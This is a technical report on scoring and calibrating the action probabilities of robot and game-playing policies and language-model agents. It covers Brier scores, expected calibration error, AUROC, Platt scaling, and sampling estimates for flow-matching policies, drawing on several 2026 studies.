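A Heist policy in the first row is slightly worse than a uniform guess. The policy in the last row is perfect whenever its output is legal, so its only errors are illegal outputs.

Solving for $B$ also magnifies errors in the total. When 80% of outputs are invalid, the formula divides by 0.2, so a total read off a chart to within 0.02 gives $B$ only to within 0.1. $B$ also describes only the steps with valid outputs, which may have been easier than the others.

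The size of the penalty for an invalid output is also a choice. For robot commands, where errors have no natural maximum, *Do Multimodal Foundation Models Truly Generalize?* gives an invalid output the error of a baseline that always outputs the average action from the training data. The aim is to penalise invalid outputs "without arbitrarily inflating metrics". The equivalent in Heist would be to give an invalid output the score of a uniform guess instead of 2.

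This choice can determine which policy scores better. For example, the two invented policies from the start of the report had the same exact match rate. The hesitant one always assigned 40% probability to its chosen action and never output an invalid action, while the certain one always assigned 100% and output invalid actions at 45% of steps.

| Measure | Hesitant policy | Certain policy |
|---|---|---|
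| Brier MAE, invalid outputs score 2 | 1.59 | 1.20 |
| Brier MAE, invalid outputs score as a uniform guess | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| Brier score, invalid outputs score 2 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Brier score, invalid outputs score as a uniform guess | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The certain policy scores better on Brier MAE under either rule, although it is overconfident and nearly half its outputs are unusable. On the Brier score, which policy does better depends on the penalty. For the certain policy, $B$ is (1.20 − 0.90) / 0.55, or about 0.55, which corresponds to 73% of its legal outputs being right. Reporting $v$ and $B$ separately gives readers this value directly and lets them apply whatever penalty suits their task.

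### Normalised and filtered versions

Guruprasad and colleagues report three further versions of Brier MAE, which they use to check whether a few extreme steps are responsible for a model's score.

The *normalised* version rescales the error at each step, $e_t$, by the smallest and largest errors that the same model made on the same game, then takes the average over all $N$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t\frac{e_t-e_{\min}}{e_{\max}-e_{\min}}$$

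Min-max normalisation sets a model's best step to 0 and its worst to 1, whatever the actual errors were, so the scores can't be used to compare models. If one policy's errors are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 and another's between 1.6 and 2.0, both get a normalised score of 0.5, although the first gave the expert's action 90% probability on average and the second gave it 10%. A uniform guess has no normalised score, because its smallest and largest errors are equal and the formula divides by zero. Dividing every model's Brier MAE by 2 would also give a scale from 0 to 1 and keep the models comparable.

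Guruprasad and colleagues treat a difference in trend between the ordinary and normalised scores as a sign that outliers matter. This is somewhat reasonable, because a single step can change the normalised score a lot. If the second policy above makes one perfect prediction after 1,000 steps, its ordinary Brier MAE stays at about 1.80, but its normalised score rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The rise reveals an unusual step, but an evaluator could find the same step by looking at the smallest error.

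The *quantile-filtered* version removes every error at or below the 5th percentile and every error at or above the 95th, then normalises the rest. In the last example, it would remove the perfect prediction and bring the score back to about 0.5. It is meant to describe the majority of predictions, but it can fail when many outputs are invalid. If more than 5% of a model's outputs score 2, the 95th percentile is 2, so the filter as defined removes all of them. For a model with 80% invalid outputs, the score would then reflect less than a fifth of its steps. The filter can remove every error from a policy that is always certain, because its errors are all 0 or 2.

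The *maximum relative* version divides the largest error by the median error. Guruprasad and colleagues interpret a value well above 1 as a sign that some predictions are extremely bad. But no error can exceed 2, so a model with a median of 1.8 can't score above 1.11, and a model with mostly invalid outputs scores exactly 1. A good policy with a median of 0.1 and one confident mistake would score 20. A value close to 1 may therefore mean only that the typical step is nearly as bad as the worst. Guruprasad and colleagues explain the low values in their results the same way.

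The plain errors show outliers more clearly. An evaluator can report the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile of the error on valid outputs, on the original scale from 0 to 2. The evaluator can compare these figures between models tested on the same steps, as long as the invalid-action rate appears beside them.

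## Testing calibration, for single actions and for whole tasks

A good Brier score requires probabilities that match how often the policy is right and that differ between right and wrong actions. To test calibration alone, an evaluator groups actions with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its actions that were right.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

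Suppose a policy takes 100 actions. It assigns 90% confidence to 50 of them, and 35 of these are right. It assigns 60% confidence to the other 50, and 30 of these are right.

A reliability diagram plots each group as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If the policy is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The 60% group's point does, because 30 out of 50 is 60%. The 90% group was right only 70% of the time, so its point lies below the diagonal, which means the policy is overconfident there. A point above the diagonal would mean underconfidence.

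Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the size of each group. If group $k$ has $n_k$ of the $N$ actions, an average confidence of $c_k$ and an accuracy of $y_k$, then

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|y_k-c_k|$$

In the example, half the actions have a gap of 0.20 and half have none, so the ECE is 0.10. Subtracting overall accuracy from average confidence shows the direction of the error, which ECE doesn't. Here the difference is 75% − 65%, or 10 points of overconfidence.

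Including invalid outputs can change the ECE a lot. The invented "certain policy" from earlier gave 100% confidence to all 550 of its legal actions, and 400 of them were right, so its ECE on legal actions is 0.27. If it was equally confident in its 450 invalid outputs and the evaluator counts them as wrong, the ECE over all 1,000 outputs is 0.60. A report should state which outputs the calculation includes.

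### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score for the same 100 actions, counting only the confidence in the chosen action, is 0.245. Lin and colleagues describe a formula from Murphy (1973) that splits this score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

| Part | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Squared gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.5 × 0.20² + 0.5 × 0² | 0.02 |
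| Resolution | Squared distance of each group's accuracy from the overall 65% | 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.05² | 0.0025 |
| Uncertainty | How unpredictable the outcomes are overall | 0.65 × 0.35 | 0.2275 |

Despite its name, "reliability" measures error, so lower is better. Higher resolution is better because it means the policy's confidence separates actions that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely to be right.

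If the policy reported 65% for every action, its calibration would be perfect, with an ECE of zero, and its Brier score would improve to 0.2275. But its confidence would be useless for deciding which actions a person should check, because it would always be the same. If the policy instead kept its two groups and lowered the 90% to 70%, its Brier score would be 0.225, so distinguishing between the groups improves the score by only 0.0025.

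Evaluators often measure this ability to separate cases with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right action has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The example policy scores 0.55 and the constant forecast 0.5.

Near-constant forecasts also occur in practice. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of estimating whether an AI agent had completed its task. One method used the probability that a separate language model gave to the agent's final action. On a set of software problems, this method's ECE was 0.10, the second-lowest in the comparison, but its AUROC was 0.47. Most of its estimates were close to the agents' overall success rate of 73%, so they were roughly calibrated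 but did not identify which runs had failed.

### Bins and sample size

Real policies usually produce more than two confidence levels, so evaluators sort actions into bins by confidence. Equal-width bins cover ranges of the same size, such as 80% to 90% and 90% to 100%. If a policy is nearly always more than 90% confident, almost all its actions fall into a single bin. Equal-mass bins avoid this by putting the same number of actions into each.

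Using too few bins can hide calibration errors. If 40 of the 50 actions at 60% confidence had been right, the policy would have been 20 points underconfident in that group and 20 points overconfident in the other. Its ECE would be 0.20 with two bins but zero with one, because the errors would cancel.

Using too many bins inflates the measured calibration error through chance. With 500 trials in 12 bins, each bin has about 42 trials. If a policy is perfectly calibrated and right about 80% of the time, each bin's accuracy will still differ from its confidence by about 5 points on average, which gives an ECE of about 0.05. Ten times as many trials would reduce this to about 0.016.

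An evaluator can use simulation to estimate how large an ECE chance alone would produce. The simulation keeps the policy's confidences, draws each outcome at random with the stated probability, computes the ECE, and repeats this 1,000 times. The policy's measured ECE is good evidence of miscalibration only if it is higher than nearly all the simulated values.

The ECE of one agent's forecasts was 2.3 times as high at its worst step as overall. Lin and colleagues checked this result with a similar simulation and found that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically have had a ratio of 2.2, because few runs reached the later steps.

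### Confidence in an action and confidence in a task

"80% confident" can mean that this action has an 80% chance of being right or that the whole task has an 80% chance of succeeding. An evaluator can test the first claim with recorded expert actions but needs complete runs to test the second.

Multiplying the confidences for each step does not reliably give the chance of completing the task. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task in which one coin toss decides both steps. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% confidence is calibrated for each, and multiplying gives 25%. But the task succeeds 50% of the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

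They measured the same effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent acts through text. They counted a step as right if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49.0% of runs would have no mistakes in those steps. The actual share was 62.2%. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 13.9% and the actual share 27.4%. Mistakes tended to occur in the same runs, which left more runs without any than predicted.

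Overconfidence has the opposite effect, which can be much larger. If a policy is 95% confident at each of ten steps but right only 90% of the time, multiplying its confidences gives a 60% chance that all ten steps are right, but the true chance is 35% if the steps are independent. In another of their experiments, agents answered chains of four questions. The ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers but 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains when the researchers multiplied the confidences.

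### How well robot policies predict success

In the LIBERO experiments mentioned earlier, Zollo and Zemel used a robot policy's confidence in its first command to predict whether it would complete the whole task. The two may be related, because a policy is likely to be more confident in familiar situations, where it is also more likely to succeed. But training on single commands does not make the policy's confidence in a command equal to its probability of completing the task.

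Their results cover 22 combinations of model and task set. The four token-based VLAs were tested on four task sets, and the 8-bit and 4-bit versions of OpenVLA on three of them. Each combination had 500 trials, with 50 random starting positions for each of ten tasks. Confidence was the average token probability, their default measure, taken before the robot moved, when a warning is most useful. The table gives the success rate and ECE for the full-precision models.

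| Task set | OpenVLA | MolmoAct | UniVLA | NORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 82.8%, 0.088 | 86.0%, 0.113 | 97.2%, 0.162 | 89.4%, 0.099 |
| Object | 88.0%, 0.060 | 93.6%, 0.046 | 96.2%, 0.082 | 96.0%, 0.210 |
| Goal | 75.8%, 0.151 | 84.6%, 0.129 | 95.8%, 0.116 | 88.0%, 0.065 |
| LIBERO-10 | 53.2%, 0.381 | 77.2%, 0.175 | 93.2%, 0.134 | 67.4%, 0.184 |

In these figures, the link between success and calibration mentioned earlier is clear only for OpenVLA and MolmoAct. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of the Spatial trials, which left almost no room for overconfidence, so its ECE of 0.162 must come mainly from underconfidence.

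The Brier score improved with the success rate for all four models. Part of the improvement is arithmetic, because when nearly every trial succeeds, outcomes are easy to predict and the uncertainty part of the score shrinks regardless of the model's confidence.

A constant forecast is a harder test. In all 22 combinations, always predicting that combination's success rate would have had a better Brier score than the model's own confidence. For OpenVLA on the Goal tasks, the constant would have scored 0.183 and the model scored 0.207. The comparison favours the constant, which uses a success rate nobody could know exactly in advance, and in a few combinations the difference is tiny. Still, miscalibration worsened the Brier scores of the raw confidences by more than their ability to distinguish trials improved them.

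Zollo and Zemel replaced each trial's confidence with the model's average confidence on that task set, and the Brier scores generally changed little. This also suggests that confidence in the first command gives little information about which trials will fail.

### Calibration during a task

On three task sets, the calibration of OpenVLA and its 8-bit version improved sharply until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or worsened, in some cases returning to about its starting level. The difference in average confidence between successful and failed trials was also usually largest near the middle. UniVLA showed a similar rise and fall.

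The late decline may occur because the policy can still have high confidence in its next movement when the chance of completing the task is close to zero. For example, the task may become impossible once the robot has knocked over a bottle.

Averaging the confidence over all steps so far improved the Brier score throughout the task but generally made the ECE worse. The averages helped to identify failures because they were lower for failed trials. But they were still far too high. Near the end of the task, the least confident group had a high average confidence and almost no successes.

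Zollo and Zemel show how an operator might use these signals with a robot that must put a wine bottle on a rack. They propose a rule that would stop the robot if it was close to an object and its confidence was in the lowest 10% for that stage of the task. In one failed trial, confidence dropped sharply before the robot knocked the bottle over, so the rule might have prevented the accident. In another trial, confidence fell below the threshold while the robot was grasping the bottle, but the robot still succeeded.

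These are a few selected trials, and the researchers did not build a system to detect nearby objects. They also measured progress as a percentage of the trial's final length, which nobody knows until the trial ends. A live system would have to estimate progress another way, such as from the number of steps so far.

### Prompt ensembles

A prompt ensemble averages a policy's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction. Zollo and Zemel used 20 rephrasings of each instruction, which GPT-4o-mini wrote. The robot still followed the original instruction.

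| Model and task set | ECE, original instruction | ECE, average of 20 rephrasings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 |

The ensemble reduced OpenVLA's ECE by about 40% on two task sets and 24% on the third, but it made little difference to the other models. OpenVLA's improvement persisted when the researchers used other prompts to generate the rephrasings, and using more rephrasings generally helped.

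The Brier scores improved much less, for example from 0.150 to 0.145 for OpenVLA on the Spatial tasks. The ensemble therefore mainly brought average confidence closer to the success rate. Zollo and Zemel attribute the gain to cancelling out random effects of wording. Alternatively, unfamiliar wording may lower confidence in general, which would improve the calibration of any overconfident model. Comparing average confidence before and after rewording would help to separate the two explanations.

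### Platt scaling

Platt scaling corrects confidence using trials whose outcomes are known. It replaces each confidence $c$ with

$$g(c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha c+\beta)}}$$

and chooses the numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that give the best logarithmic score on those trials. In the example with 100 actions, $\alpha$ is about 1.47 and $\beta$ about −0.48. The formula then turns 90% into 70% and leaves 60% unchanged, which removes the calibration error on these data. With many confidence levels, two numbers can't usually correct every gap.

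Platt scaling does not change the policy's actions. If $\alpha$ is positive, it also keeps the confidences in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. It can make the policy's probabilities more accurate, but it can't make them better at separating good actions from bad ones.

The same correction may not suit every dimension of a robot command. Demonstrations nearly always include opening or closing the gripper but may rarely include turning the wrist. When Zollo and Zemel used the confidence in each dimension separately to predict task success, the ECE differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions. No dimension was consistently the best or worst.

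They therefore fitted a separate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each of the seven dimensions and averaged the corrected confidences. They tested this on MolmoAct and three versions of OpenVLA, fitting the parameters on 100 trials and evaluating on the other 400, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. Separate corrections consistently gave a lower ECE than a single correction, in some cases by almost 20%.

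All these results come from simulation, with models their developers had fine-tuned on the same kinds of tasks. Real robots also face sensor noise, delays and hardware faults. Zollo and Zemel warn that their results are not evidence that the policies are safe in the real world, and note that a well-calibrated robot may still fail often. Measuring calibration on real robots to the same standard would take thousands of runs.

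### Language-model agents become overconfident late in a run

Agents that use language models can state their confidence in words. Lin and colleagues had agents report two numbers at every step, the chance that the current action was right and the chance that the whole task would succeed. The agents had up to six steps to answer a HotpotQA question, which requires facts from several articles, or up to 50 steps to do an ALFWorld household task.

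The last two columns give the average stated chance of task success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points. A positive number means overconfidence.

| Model | Task | Runs | Success rate | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 300 | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 300 | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 512 | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
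| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 416 | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models were much more overconfident late in a run, though Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 steps. In ALFWorld, successful runs tend to end early, so a run that is still going at step 45 will probably fail. The agents did not lower their forecasts nearly enough to reflect this.

A single ECE for all steps does not show this pattern. Recalibrating all of Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts together lowered its overall ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, but its late forecasts remained about as overconfident as before. Evaluators should therefore report the gap between confidence and success at each stage of the run, along with the number of runs that reached that stage.

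In ALFWorld, the step number alone predicted success better than the agents' own forecasts did. A formula that used only the step number had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs, compared with 0.533 for the model's forecasts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.768 and 0.293. An AUROC below 0.5 means higher confidence was associated with failure. On HotpotQA, where runs were short, Gemini's forecasts predicted success better than the step number did.

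The results also show why evaluators need to test confidence in actions and confidence in tasks separately. Late in its ALFWorld runs, Qwen3.5-9B underestimated by 31 points the chance that its current action was right, but overestimated by 42 points its chance of completing the task. The evidence on long tasks comes only from these two small models, so larger models may behave differently.

### Steps from one run are not independent

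All the steps in a run share the same final outcome. If an agent makes 100 runs of 50 steps each, the evaluator has 5,000 forecasts but only 100 outcomes. If half the runs succeed, treating the 5,000 steps as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points for the success rate, but the real figure is 5 points.

Lin and colleagues therefore calculated their uncertainty ranges by resampling. An evaluator draws complete runs at random, with repeats allowed, until the new sample has as many runs as the original, then recalculates the ECE and repeats the process many times. If the agent attempts the same task several times, as in ALFWorld, the evaluator should draw whole tasks instead of individual runs, because attempts at an easy task tend to succeed together.

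Any recalibration belongs inside this loop too. In the HotpotQA experiment, refitting it for each new sample roughly doubled the width of the ranges.

Tests of single actions have a milder form of the same problem. Each recorded Heist step has its own expert action, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a policy that errs on one will probably err on the next. Resampling whole recorded games accounts for this.

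### Learning from outcomes

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to forecast its own success. The agent stated its confidence, from 0 to 100, with every action. After each run, a version of the Brier score was used to reward each step according to how close its stated confidence was to the outcome. In the main experiment, the agent trained on ALFWorld tasks for 120 rounds, with six attempts at each task.

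Four variants of this training lowered the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, without a clear loss in task success. But much of this gain came from learning the base rate, as Hathidara points out. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs were more common and longer. The agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. The trained agents had Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054, and always answering 5.7% would have scored 0.054.

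Training also made the agents somewhat better at telling success from failure, raising the AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. But when Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, training made no detectable difference. The agents had become better at recognising which tasks they would fail, but not at noticing when a particular attempt was going wrong. In a second environment, TextWorld, training did help the agents tell successful attempts at the same task from failed ones in the early steps.

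*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate predictor of success. The predictor summarises the token probabilities from a complete run in 48 numbers, such as the agent's confidence at the first and last steps and how much it varied in between. It then turns these into a probability of success using a formula like Platt scaling, but with up to 48 inputs instead of one. The researchers tested it on eight benchmarks, and the table compares it with the agent's stated confidence on three of them.

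| Benchmark | ECE, stated | ECE, predictor | AUROC, stated | AUROC, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

Calibration improved most on Humanity's Last Exam, but the AUROC hardly changed there. The predictor had mainly learned that the agent usually fails. It also had an advantage over the agent's stated confidence because it was trained on the outcomes of similar runs.

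The predictor's calibration did not always carry over to new tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. It ranked the runs (AUROC 0.645) almost exactly as well as when they trained it on the exam itself, but it was poorly calibrated (ECE 0.504) and predicted far too many successes.

Training on a wider range of tasks lowered the ECE. A predictor trained on seven benchmarks had an ECE of 0.118 on the eighth, GAIA, a test of tool-using assistants. A predictor trained directly on GAIA had a slightly higher ECE of 0.142 but a better Brier score and AUROC.

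Researchers have also begun to use outcomes to calibrate robot policies. *VLAConf* (2026) estimates the chance of success from a VLA's internal representations and calibrates the estimate on recorded outcomes. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) trains a predictor on how confidence develops during a task, using a Brier score adapted to sequences. *CalVLA* (2026) instead trains the policy's own action probabilities on task outcomes. These probabilities detected failures better than several untrained measures of confidence, but the average success rate fell. Anyone who trains a policy this way should check its success rate as well as its calibration.

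### Models do not act on their stated confidence

Well-calibrated confidence is useful only if a person or program acts on it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether language models act on their own confidence. The models could answer a question or decline. They gained one point for a right answer, lost $\lambda$ points for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The prompt stated the value of $\lambda$.

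A model with confidence $c$ can expect to gain by answering only if

$$c>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of 10 it needs about 91%, and with a penalty of 100 about 99%.

The models almost never declined to answer, even at the highest penalties. Their stated confidence stayed about the same, so rising confidence does not explain why they kept answering. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

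Wang and colleagues then applied the formula themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer should count. This improved the scores of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam when the penalty was 10 or more. GPT-5 mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

But all ten scores remained below zero, so the models would have scored higher by never answering. Their stated confidence was too high for the formula to work properly, with ECEs between 0.47 and 0.85. These tests covered only question answering, but they suggest developers should not rely on a model to stop when it is unsure. A separate program can enforce the threshold, provided it uses recalibrated confidence.

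## Scoring a model that exposes no logits

The calculations so far need a probability for every action. Guruprasad and colleagues had no such probabilities for Pi0 Base, so they left it out of their Brier results "due to a lack of logits in its inference architecture". MultiNet 0.2 reports an exact match rate and an invalid-action rate for Pi0 Base, but no Brier MAE.

A model without logits may still have action probabilities. What an evaluator can do depends on why the logits are missing:

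- Flow-matching and diffusion policies, such as Pi0 Base, start from random noise and can give different actions for the same observation. An evaluator can estimate the probability of each action by running the policy repeatedly.
- A policy with a regression head gives the same action every time, so repeated runs add nothing.
- A closed language model, such as GPT-5, computes token probabilities, but its provider may not return them. The evaluator can sample many replies or have the model write its probabilities down.

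### From noise to an action

A flow-matching policy starts with a list of random numbers, $x_0$, drawn from a normal distribution. Its network takes the current list and the observation $s$ and outputs a velocity $v$, which is the direction and speed at which the list should change. The policy moves the list a short way and repeats this $T$ times:

$$x_{j+1}=x_j+\frac{1}{T}\,v(x_j,\,j/T,\,s)$$

The final list is the action. Most robot policies produce a chunk, meaning a short series of future actions, in one go.

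Only the starting noise is random, so the same noise always leads to the same action. But the policy normally draws new noise each time it acts, so the probability of an action is the share of draws that lead to it. Suppose the starting noise for a Heist policy is a single number. Draws above −0.25 end near 7 (right), and lower draws end near 5 (up). About 60% of draws from a standard normal distribution are above −0.25, so the policy moves right about 60% of the time.

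These probabilities are meaningful because the network learns the average velocity that leads from noise to the demonstrated actions. A perfectly trained policy would therefore reproduce each action as often as the demonstrators took it in that situation. Real networks only approximate this, and Procgen is far from anything a robot policy trained on. Both are reasons to include the policy's probabilities in the evaluation.

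Diffusion policies also turn noise into actions, and some add more noise along the way. The sampling method below works for them too.

### Counting repeated draws

The evaluator runs the policy $K$ times on the same observation, with fresh noise each time, and converts each output to a game action in the usual way. An action's estimated probability is its share of the $K$ draws, with invalid draws counted as a separate class. The conversion has to come before any averaging, because a left and a right could otherwise average out to "do nothing".

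Suppose 20 draws for one Heist frame give 12 moves right, five moves up and three invalid outputs. The estimated probabilities are 60%, 25% and 15%. If the expert moved right, the two scores are

$$\text{Brier MAE}=0.40+0.25+0.15=0.80$$

$$\text{Brier score}=0.40^2+0.25^2+0.15^2=0.245$$

Brier MAE needs no correction. It equals $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the expert's action. The share of draws that match the expert's action is an unbiased estimate of $p$, and because Brier MAE is linear in $p$, the Brier MAE computed from that share is unbiased too. This holds for any number of draws $K$, even $K=1$, when every step scores either 0 or 2.

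Guruprasad and colleagues therefore already had what they needed to score Pi0 Base. If their program drew new noise at every step, Pi0 Base's Brier MAE is twice the share of steps at which the model failed to match the expert. This score adds no information to the exact match rate, but reporting it would have put Pi0 Base on the same scale as OpenVLA.

Twenty draws from a single frame would show whether a policy was uncertain about that frame. In Overcooked, Guruprasad and colleagues found that Pi0 mostly repeated two of the 36 pairs of actions, whatever the image showed. In games such as Bigfish, Climber and Maze, they found that Pi0 Base spread its outputs over several actions, which they interpret as uncertainty in unfamiliar situations. But their charts combine many frames, with one output for each, so a policy that was certain of one action in some frames and of another action in others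 would produce the same charts.

### The sampling bias in the Brier score

The squared score is too high on average when it comes from a limited number of draws. If the true probability of action $i$ is $p_i$, the share of draws $\hat p_i$ varies around it with variance $p_i(1-p_i)/K$. Squaring turns that variation into extra error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,(\hat p_i-o_i)^2=(p_i-o_i)^2+\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{K}$$

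Over all actions, the bias adds up to $(1-\sum_i p_i^2)/K$. The evaluator doesn't know the true probabilities but can substitute the estimated ones, dividing by $K-1$ instead of $K$ because estimated shares understate the variance slightly. The corrected score is

$$\sum_i(\hat p_i-o_i)^2-\frac{1-\sum_i\hat p_i^2}{K-1}$$

In the example, the squares of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 add up to 0.445. The correction is (1 − 0.445) / 19, or 0.029, which lowers the score from 0.245 to 0.216.

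The bias is large when there are few draws. If the true probabilities were exactly 60%, 25% and 15%, the true Brier score would be 0.245, and the uncorrected estimates would average:

| Draws per step | Average uncorrected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.25 |

With one draw, the uncorrected Brier score equals the Brier MAE, so it also favours overconfident policies. With a few draws, it is a mixture of the Brier score and the Brier MAE. The bias also penalises uncertain policies more than certain ones, so comparing uncorrected scores from samples with scores from logits is unfair.

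The correction needs at least two draws and removes the bias but not the noise. With 20 draws, the standard error of the 60% is 11 percentage points. This error is large for a single step, but it mostly averages out over thousands of steps.

Testing calibration takes more draws, because it requires a confidence for each step. Using the most common action's share of the draws as that confidence can make a calibrated policy look overconfident. For example, if a policy is equally likely to move right or up, the more common move has an average share of 69% in five draws and 59% in 20, although its true probability is 50%. The evaluator can avoid this bias by using half the draws to choose the action and the other half to estimate its probability.

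The logarithmic score works poorly when probabilities are estimated from samples. An action with a true probability of 5% is absent from 20 draws 36% of the time. Its estimated probability is then zero, so the score is infinite if the expert takes that action.

The main drawback is computing time. Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, measured it for Pi0.5, a newer relative of Pi0 Base, on an A100 graphics processor. One action chunk took 68 milliseconds and 20 chunks took 583, only about 8.5 times as long, probably because the policy processes the images and the instruction only once. At these speeds, 20 draws for each of 10,000 frames would take about 97 minutes, compared with 11 for one draw each, which is practical for an offline test.

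### Policies that always give the same action

A regression head gives the same action every time it is sampled on the same input, so its Brier score and Brier MAE are both twice its error rate, as they are for any policy that always puts all its probability on one action. A flow-matching policy also gives identical samples if its program reuses the same starting noise, so an evaluator should check the random seed before concluding that a policy puts all its probability on one action.

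An evaluator could measure how far a regression head's outputs usually fall from the expert's actions on separate recordings, then place a bell curve of that width around each output. The resulting probabilities would be worth scoring, but they would describe the policy and the evaluator's curve together, and a report should label them that way.

### Likelihoods along the flow

An evaluator can also calculate how likely a flow-matching policy was to produce a particular action, without waiting for it to turn up in a sample. The calculation follows how the flow squeezes or spreads nearby points. Where points move closer together, probability becomes denser. As Lv, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in a Single Pass*, explain, the logarithm of the density changes along the path at a rate of minus the divergence of the velocity, where the divergence measures how fast nearby points move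 apart. Over the whole path,

$$\log p(x_1)=\log p(x_0)-\int_0^1 \operatorname{div} v(x_t,t)\,dt$$

To score the expert's action, the evaluator runs the flow backwards from that action to find the noise that would have produced it. The density of that noise is known, and the change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the action. The negative logarithm of that density is a logarithmic score for continuous actions.

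Computing the divergence takes the most time. For a chunk of ten robot actions with seven dimensions each, an exact calculation needs 70 derivatives at every step of the flow. The usual shortcut, Hutchinson's estimator, measures how the velocity responds to random vectors of +1s and −1s, called probes, and averages the results. Lv and colleagues used 64 probes for images. Ben-Ami and colleagues used 40 probes at a single point of the flow, which raised the time per decision from 68 to 204 milliseconds. At that rate, probing all ten steps would add about 1.4 seconds, more than twice the total time for 20 draws. Using fewer probes would be faster but would make the estimate noisier.

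The result is also the wrong quantity for a game such as Heist, because it is a density rather than a probability. A density can exceed 1 and depends on the units, so switching from metres to centimetres changes the logarithmic score by 4.6 for every dimension measured in metres. To get the probability of moving right, the evaluator would have to integrate the density over every output that rounds to 7 and over all possible values of the 31 numbers that MultiNet discards. Sampling does this automatically. Likelihoods are more useful for comparing robot policies that output continuous commands in the same units.

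### Uncertainty signals from inside the flow

A robot that must decide quickly whether to stop can't always wait for 20 draws. Several methods from 2026 instead look for signs of uncertainty in the calculation that produced the action.

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, start from the case of complete certainty. If a policy would output the same action whatever the noise, every path from noise to action is a straight line at constant speed. If several actions are possible, the path tends to change direction or speed as the policy settles on one. Their measure, accel, adds up the changes in velocity along the path and divides by the average speed:

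$$\text{accel}=\frac{T\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\lVert v_j-v_{j-1}\rVert}{\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

The policy has already computed these velocities, so accel costs almost nothing.

Rao and colleagues tested accel by comparing it with the spread of repeated draws from the same observation. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.83, where 1 means that both measures put the observations in the same order. Using only the early part of the path raised the range to 0.59–0.84, but they chose the best length for each combination after seeing the results.

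They also used accel to detect failing runs in eight simulated settings and on one real robot. They set the alarm threshold from successful runs, aiming for a 10% false-alarm rate. On average, accel detected 69% of failures, with results ranging from 40% to 94% across settings. The best competing method, which trains a detector on both successful and failed runs, averaged 64%, and the best method based on repeated draws averaged 58%.

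Many of the failures it missed were confident mistakes. In one, the robot turned on the wrong burner instead of turning off the correct one, and accel stayed low. Sampling the policy repeatedly would probably not have caught this either, because the policy had misinterpreted the instruction and was not uncertain about which action to take.

DUAC, the method of Ben-Ami and colleagues, uses the divergence near the end of the flow to estimate how much the action could still change. This estimate mostly excludes uncertainty about which strategy the policy will choose. When a robot had to put two moka pots on a stove, sampled chunks varied widely because the robot could begin with either pot, but DUAC rose only slightly. DUAC is therefore more useful for deciding when a robot should look again and replan than for scoring agreement with an expert. If the expert begins with the left pot and the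 policy does so half the time, the probability of a match is at most 50%, however smoothly the policy would carry out either plan.

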